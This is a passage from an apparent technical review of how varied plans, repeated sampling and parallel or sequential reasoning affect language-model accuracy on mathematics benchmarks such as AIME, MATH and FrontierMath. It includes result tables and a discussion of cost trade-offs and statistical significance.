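*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a similar reward. Its judge was a larger model from the same family as the model being trained, and chains in large groups received a weaker training signal. After training with this reward, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@k on AIME 2024 and 2025, averaged over $k$ from 1 to 256, was 0.335, compared with 0.302 before training and 0.273 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

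The evidence that the model used more approaches is weaker. It comes from checking 20 AIME problems by hand against methods from human solutions. The trained model found more methods than it had before training on four problems, and the same number on the other sixteen. On one geometry problem, it went from two of the five methods to all five. But the check didn't include a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It also counted methods across all the correct solutions in 32 attempts, so a more accurate model had more chances to show each method.

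### Equal pools with one, two or four approaches

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a variety of approaches improves the final answer. GPT-5.2 wrote four plans for each problem from MATH. They kept 469 problems that had at least three distinct plans with which Qwen3-4B could reach the right answer. Three other models then wrote several solutions for each plan, and Lee and colleagues assembled pools of equal size from one, two or four plans. A single attempt is equally accurate on average in all of these pools, so any difference comes from combining the attempts. With eight attempts, the results were:

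| Model and measure | One approach | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, majority vote | 55.6% | 59.9% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, best-of-N | 63.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, pass@8 | 75.3% | 78.5% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, majority vote | 41.3% | 47.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-N | 43.7% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, pass@8 | 61.7% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, majority vote | 64.4% | 67.6% | 69.5% |
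| GPT-4o-mini, best-of-N | 70.1% | 73.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, pass@8 | 79.5% | 83.1% | 85.3% |

The baseline uses one random plan for all eight attempts, so the inequality behind the theorem on varied prompts guarantees that mixed pools have an average pass@8 at least as high as the baseline's. Majority voting has no such guarantee, so its gains of 5 to 11 points are more informative.

Lee and colleagues measured these gains against a single random plan and did not include ordinary sampling in this test. A model without a plan chooses its own approach for each attempt. It may choose one that it can carry out well, and it may already use more than one across attempts. Ordinary sampling could therefore do better than a single random plan, and nobody knows how much of the advantage of four plans would remain in that comparison.

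This largely explains why neither Nitarach nor Wang, Chen and colleagues found a consistent benefit from varied prompts under a vote. They compared varied prompts with ordinary sampling without selecting problems on which several approaches work. When several plans can reach the right answer but lead to different wrong ones, mixing them spreads the wrong votes across different answers.

Suppose instead that only one of the four plans works, giving the right answer 60% of the time, and the other three each give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If one plan is picked at random and used for every sample, a vote over many samples is right a quarter of the time. If the samples are spread across all four plans, the right answer gets 15% of the votes and the wrong one 45%, so the vote is always wrong. The selection of problems removes most cases like this one, keeping about a third of the MATH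 training problems, nearly half of OlympiadBench and only 9 of the 1,319 problems from GSM8K.

The gains were smaller when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, as in GuidedSampling. The accuracy of a vote over eight attempts rose 2.1 points, from 66.1% with one approach to 68.2% with four, compared with 5.1 points when the stronger GPT-5.2 wrote the plans.

A model also has to be able to carry out the alternative approaches. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions with different approaches in a single response, and another copy to write one approach in three formats. The copy that varied its approach was 11.7 points more accurate than the other on problems whose alternative approaches the original model could follow. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could follow them, the advantage was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 7.5. On OlympiadBench,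 the average accuracy of the three solutions was 12.1 points higher, but coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, was 4.0 points higher.

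## Do the gains hold on hard problems, with strong models and at equal cost?

Most of the gains described so far come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The best systems are much stronger and work on much harder problems. A user who pays for varied attempts could instead spend the same money on longer attempts or on more of them.

### Gains in smaller and larger models

Three studies tested one method on both a weaker and a stronger model, and each time the stronger model gained fewer percentage points:

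| Method, benchmark and measure | Model | Ordinary sampling | With the method | Share of unsolved problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned sampling, 90 AIME problems, pass@64 | Qwen3-1.7B | 53.3% | 62.2% | 19% |
| Planned sampling, 90 AIME problems, pass@64 | Qwen3-4B | 65.6% | 70.0% | 13% |
| GuidedSampling, MATH, pass@50 | Phi-4-mini | 71.8% | 80.8% | 32% |
| GuidedSampling, MATH, pass@50 | Gemma-3-27B | 81.0% | 83.8% | 15% |
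| Added ideas, HumanEval, coverage | Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9% | 96.3% | 60% |
| Added ideas, HumanEval, coverage | Qwen2.5-72B | 96.3% | 98.2% | 50% |

The last column adjusts for the fact that a stronger model has fewer problems left to gain. The two models gained similar shares on HumanEval, but the stronger model gained a smaller share in mathematics. Wu, Bai and colleagues found that planned sampling's largest gain on any one benchmark was 13.4 points with the 1.7B model and 6.7 with the 4B model. On a 30-problem benchmark, those gains amount to four problems and two problems.

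There are exceptions. GuidedSampling added 10.3 points for Gemma-3-27B on OlympiadBench, where ordinary sampling left two thirds of the problems unsolved. Mode-conditioning with two teachers helped a 7-billion-parameter model more than it helped the smallest Qwen. But Nitarach found no gain from mixed prompts with gpt-oss-120b, a far stronger model than any of these.

Switching to a stronger model also helped more than planned sampling did. With 64 attempts, ordinary sampling from the 4B model solved 59 of the 90 AIME problems, while planned sampling from the 1.7B model solved 56.

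### What developers have disclosed

Google and OpenAI both offer modes that use parallel computation, but they have published little about how much it contributes. In July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's system had scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system explored several solutions at once and combined them before answering. Willison (2025) quotes a fuller description from Google, in which the model can also revise its ideas. This sounds closer to having a model read the solutions and write a new one than to taking a majority vote.

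Besides adding parallel thinking, DeepMind trained the model with new reinforcement-learning techniques, gave it a collection of high-quality solutions, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. The announcement doesn't report a score for the same model without parallel thinking.

Other olympiad results likewise show how fast the systems improved, but not how much of the improvement came from parallel attempts. OpenAI also reached gold-medal level in 2025, with what it called a general-purpose reasoning model. Neowin's *Google's Gemini matches OpenAI, securing 'gold-medal standard' at Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that the model worked without tools in two 4.5-hour sessions. A year later, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) got full marks, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. ABC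 Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports a perfect score for Huawei's system too.

Outside tests of Deep Think are more informative. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of original maths problems ranging from advanced undergraduate to research level. The answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, found that the public version of Deep Think solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 and 10% of Tier 4, the hardest tier. Epoch later measured the same 29% for a single run of GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting. A comparison between two companies' models can't isolate the effect of parallel thinking, but this one doesn't suggest a large effect.

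Epoch also gave Deep Think two hard problems from the 2024 olympiad, ten times each, and it never produced a valid proof. One asks how many tries a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct number, 3, in four of the ten runs, but its reasoning was wrong every time. Pass@10 would count this problem as solved if it checked only final answers. On the other problem, nine of the ten runs gave the same wrong value for a constant, 1 instead of 2, even though Deep Think explores several ideas within each run.

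OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes the pro version of GPT-5 as the ordinary reasoning model with a setting that uses parallel computation, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro the same way. If the versions in between work similarly, comparing "pro" with standard is close to comparing the same model with and without parallel computation.

On the 48 private problems of Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% and the standard GPT-5.2 scored 17%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. This gain of seven problems is much larger in relative terms than the gains from prompts and plans. However, Epoch ran the Pro version by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with its usual software, so the two versions may not have had the same tools.

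Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that one run of GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4. The standard model also reached 38% over ten runs, counting a problem as solved if any run solved it. If Pro had only chosen among ten ordinary attempts, it would have had to pick a correct answer almost every time there was one. It may make more attempts, let them reason longer, or combine their ideas, but OpenAI has not explained which. On one problem, Epoch thinks Pro found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work.

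Tier 4 can no longer measure such differences in the best models because it is too easy for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on a corrected version of the tier, or all but one of its 41 private problems. OpenAI also sells a pro version of this model, but the announcement's tables don't list separate results for it.

The same announcement does include one measurement of repeated attempts, on tasks that require working out what a program does without its source code. With four attempts instead of one, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's from 55.9% to 68.7%. The share of tasks left unsolved fell by 93% for Astra and 29% for Sol, so stronger models don't always benefit less from extra attempts. Extra attempts help most when a model fails a task only occasionally, and Sol seems to have failed many of the tasks on every attempt.

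### Where repeated runs flatten

The best study of repeated sampling on very hard mathematics is Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). Epoch ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3 a total of 32 times, and also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web. These are the shares solved at least once:

| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
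|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer solved problems than the one before, and for GPT-5 the last doubling added only four. The 32 runs cut the unsolved share by a factor of 1.3. The factor would have been 3.4 with the typical exponent that Levi fitted to easier benchmarks. Epoch estimated that GPT-5's solve rate would level off below 50%, but noted that the results would look much the same if the rate kept growing very slowly without a limit.

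Adding other models helped modestly, and access to new information extended the range of solvable problems more than further samples did. The 127 runs that Epoch had collected solved 57% of the problems at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that nothing else had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only model with web search, which helps on problems that depend on obscure results.

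Epoch guessed in 2025 that all these models combined would stay below 70%, even with unlimited attempts. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, has since scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, as The Decoder reports. Epoch's estimate applied only to the 2025 models, so it could not be used to predict what later training would achieve.

Errors in the benchmark may also account for part of that ceiling. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in 10%. If a problem's answer key is wrong, the measured success rate can stay at zero for any number of attempts. Not every error would have had this effect, so it isn't clear how much higher GPT-5's curve would be on the corrected problems.

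Repeated runs on Tier 4 show the same mixture of overlap and variety. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro that solved six problems each and eight between them, with four in common. GPT-5.4 solved one problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki in only one of eleven runs. According to Garry's List, a commentary site, the other ten each explored a slightly different approach without reaching the key insight. Ordinary sampling eventually found the solution, which supports the view that random variety can be enough. But one success in eleven is consistent with any success rate from 0.2% to 41%, so it is weak evidence of how many runs a similar problem would need.

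### When the success rate is zero, or close to it

If a model's success rate on a problem is zero in every mode and with every prompt and outline, no number of attempts will solve it. But an evaluator can't confirm by sampling that a rate is exactly zero. Epoch picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed, which puts the average success rate on the ten problems below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but doesn't show whether it is zero or one in a million.

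For someone with a limited budget, the distinction hardly matters unless steering can raise the rate enormously. Suppose ordinary sampling succeeds once in a million attempts:

| Steering multiplies the success rate by | pass@64 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.006% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 47% | above 99.9% |

Doubling the success rate is useless here, though it would be an excellent result on most benchmarks. A 10,000-fold increase is possible in principle if one rare idea accounts for most of the difficulty. Epoch suggests a crude model in which a problem has ten steps and GPT-5 gets each one right half the time. Its success rate is then $1/2^{10}$, and it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. An outline that supplies one of these steps halves the number of attempts needed.

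Now suppose that the model finds one of the ten steps only once in 10,000 tries. It then needs about 3.5 million attempts for an even chance of solving the problem, but only 355 with an outline that supplies the missing step. The planner still has to find that step, and a planner no stronger than the model may find it just as rarely. Published studies of steering mostly report benchmark averages, which hardly change when the success rate on one problem rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, so nobody knows how often such gains occur.

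On open research problems, cost becomes a limit long before a million attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 conjectures from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open when Epoch chose them in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with up to $300 and 72 hours, and has to write its proof in Lean. By the end of October, people or AI systems, inside and outside Epoch, had solved 17 of them. Because Lean checks proofs exactly, even a very rare success is usable. But at $300 per attempt, a success rate of one in a thousand would mean an average cost of about $300,000 per proof.

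Epoch AI allows four runs per model on another collection of unsolved problems (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). A model needs a success rate of about 16% per run to have an even chance of success within four runs. These tests therefore measure what models can do fairly reliably, and could easily miss a solution that a model would find once in a hundred runs.

### More attempts or longer ones

A model can use the same number of tokens to improve one attempt instead of making several separate ones. Two papers from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about which is better. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compares the two approaches at equal token budgets, with five open models on three benchmarks. Chains that built on earlier attempts beat a majority vote over separate chains in 95.6% of the configurations, by up to 46.7%.

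Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, found that separate attempts were better than revision for QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, two families of models that already write long chains. To make a model revise, the researchers removed the final answer from a finished chain, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model continue. They repeated this 40 times on 90 AIME problems. QwQ and the smallest R1 model became steadily less accurate. The other models they tested this way improved at first and then fluctuated.

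Most revisions kept the original answer. The models corrected a wrong answer less than 10% of the time, and the two that got worse replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. Zeng and colleagues also compared several chains for the same question and found that the correct ones were shorter on average than the wrong ones. They used this to improve majority voting by favouring answers with both many votes and short chains.

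The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. *The Sequential Edge* measures final-answer accuracy, with a majority vote as the parallel method. The main parallel advantage that Zeng and colleagues report is in coverage, meaning how often at least one attempt is right, and a vote often fails to select that right answer. Separate attempts can therefore contain more right answers than a revised chain and still score lower when the selector is weak. The outcome also depends on whether a model can recognise its own mistakes. Neither paper justifies a general rule, so a developer would have to test the particular model and selector.

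Longer chains improve accuracy up to a point. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, accuracy on AIME suffered when chains could not exceed 16,000 tokens, and higher limits added little. In *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on olympiad problems with several images rose almost steadily up to a similar length, 16,384 tokens. It is sensible to give each attempt enough tokens to finish before sampling more attempts.

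### Waiting time and early stopping

Methods that use the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time. Parallel chains run side by side, so the user waits only for the longest one, while each revision has to wait for the one before it. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-Probe*, measured both quantities for several ways of voting. These are the averages for Qwen3-0.6B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025:

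| Method | Accuracy | Tokens the user waits for | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 64 parallel chains | 22.8% | 31,600 | 945,700 |
| One chain at a time, stopping once the vote seems settled | 22.8% | 680,000 | 680,000 |
| The same, in small batches | 22.8% | 181,400 | 926,500 |
| Parallel-Probe | 23.3% | 20,300 | 735,300 |

Sampling one chain at a time used 28% fewer tokens than the full vote but took more than 21 times as long. With Qwen3-1.7B, it used 48% fewer. It is a good choice for users who pay by the token and can wait longer for an answer.

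Parallel-Probe starts all the chains together and checks them at regular intervals, which were every 500 tokens in the experiments. At each check, it interrupts each chain, inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, and records the answer the model would give at that point. It stops all the chains once the most common answer has stayed the same for several checks in a row, and drops any chain whose answer keeps differing from the majority's. Neither rule applies during a warm-up period, because early majorities are unreliable.

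On average, the answer that eventually won the vote first took the lead after 31% of the length of the longest chain. Parallel-Probe can't skip all of the remaining 69%, because it can't determine at that point whether the lead will last. It cut waiting time by up to 35.8% and total tokens by up to about 26%, with roughly the same accuracy. Zheng and colleagues calculated these savings by replaying stored chains.

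Dropping chains that disagree makes sense only if the system will take a majority vote. This rule removes a right answer that appears in only two of 64 chains, so it discards the cases in which a reader or a proof checker could do better than the vote.

### How a limit can make extra attempts harmful

With a fixed total budget, more attempts mean shorter ones. Let $p(L)$ be the success rate on a problem when each attempt may use $L$ tokens, and let $B$ be the total number of tokens available. There is room for $B/L$ attempts, and they all fail with probability

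$$\bigl(1-p(L)\bigr)^{B/L}=e^{-B\,h(L)},\qquad h(L)=\frac{-\ln\bigl(1-p(L)\bigr)}{L}.$$

The best length is the one with the largest $h(L)$, which for small success rates is simply the success rate per token. Suppose the budget is 128,000 tokens and a typical solution needs somewhat less than 16,000:

| Attempts | Tokens for each | Assumed success rate | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
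| 1 | 128,000 | 0.35 | 35% |
| 8 | 16,000 | 0.30 | 94% |
| 32 | 4,000 | 0.02 | 48% |
| 128 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Going from one attempt to eight greatly raises the chance of success, but going from eight to 32 halves it. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real votes by Qwen3-0.6B on AIME 2024. At the same total budget, accuracy varied considerably with how they split it between the number of chains and their length, and increasing either one did not always help.

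A time limit has the same effect once the processor is fully occupied, because every extra attempt slows the others. Nitarach gives this explanation for why the AIMO 3 entry scored lower with 32 attempts per problem than with eight.

A steering method that doubles the computation per attempt should be compared with twice as many ordinary attempts. With Levi's typical exponent, doubling the attempts solves about 22% of the problems still unsolved, so the method has to solve more than that. Planned sampling adds little computation, and Wu, Bai and colleagues report that with the 1.7B model on AIME it matched 64 ordinary attempts with 67% less computation. However, when extra attempts help as little as they do for GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a method can achieve a saving this large by solving very few additional problems. Halving the number of GPT-5 runs from 32 to 16 lost only 1.5 points.

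### What a small benchmark can show

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Two methods tested on the same problems can be compared using only the problems that exactly one of them solved. If the methods are equally good, each of these problems is like a coin toss. A 5–0 split in either direction would happen by chance 6% of the time, and a 6–0 split 3%. By the usual 5% standard, a new method that fails on none of the problems the old one solved must therefore solve at least six more. That is a gain of 20 points on 30 problems, 6.7 points on 90, and 1.2 points on MATH-500.

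The method needs eight wins if it has one loss, and ten if it has two. With the 1.7B model, planned sampling solved eight more of the 90 AIME problems than ordinary sampling, which passes the test only if it lost no more than two that ordinary sampling had solved. With the 4B model it solved four more, which can't pass even if it lost none.

The difference between GPT-5.2 Pro and the standard model is also borderline statistically significant. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the pro version solved 15 problems, including 11 of the 13 that any earlier run had solved. If the standard model's eight were among those 13, the pro version missed at most two of those eight. A difference this large would arise by chance between 1.6% and 6.5% of the time, depending on how many it missed. Even large gaps can be uncertain on a benchmark of this size. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier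 4 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen, and Epoch reports that this difference is not statistically significant.

Running more attempts at each problem doesn't remove the need for a larger benchmark. If a method newly solves 5% of problems but fails on 2% that the baseline solves, an evaluator needs about 600 problems for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. That is as many problems as AIME publishes in twenty years, and today's models have probably seen most of those in training.
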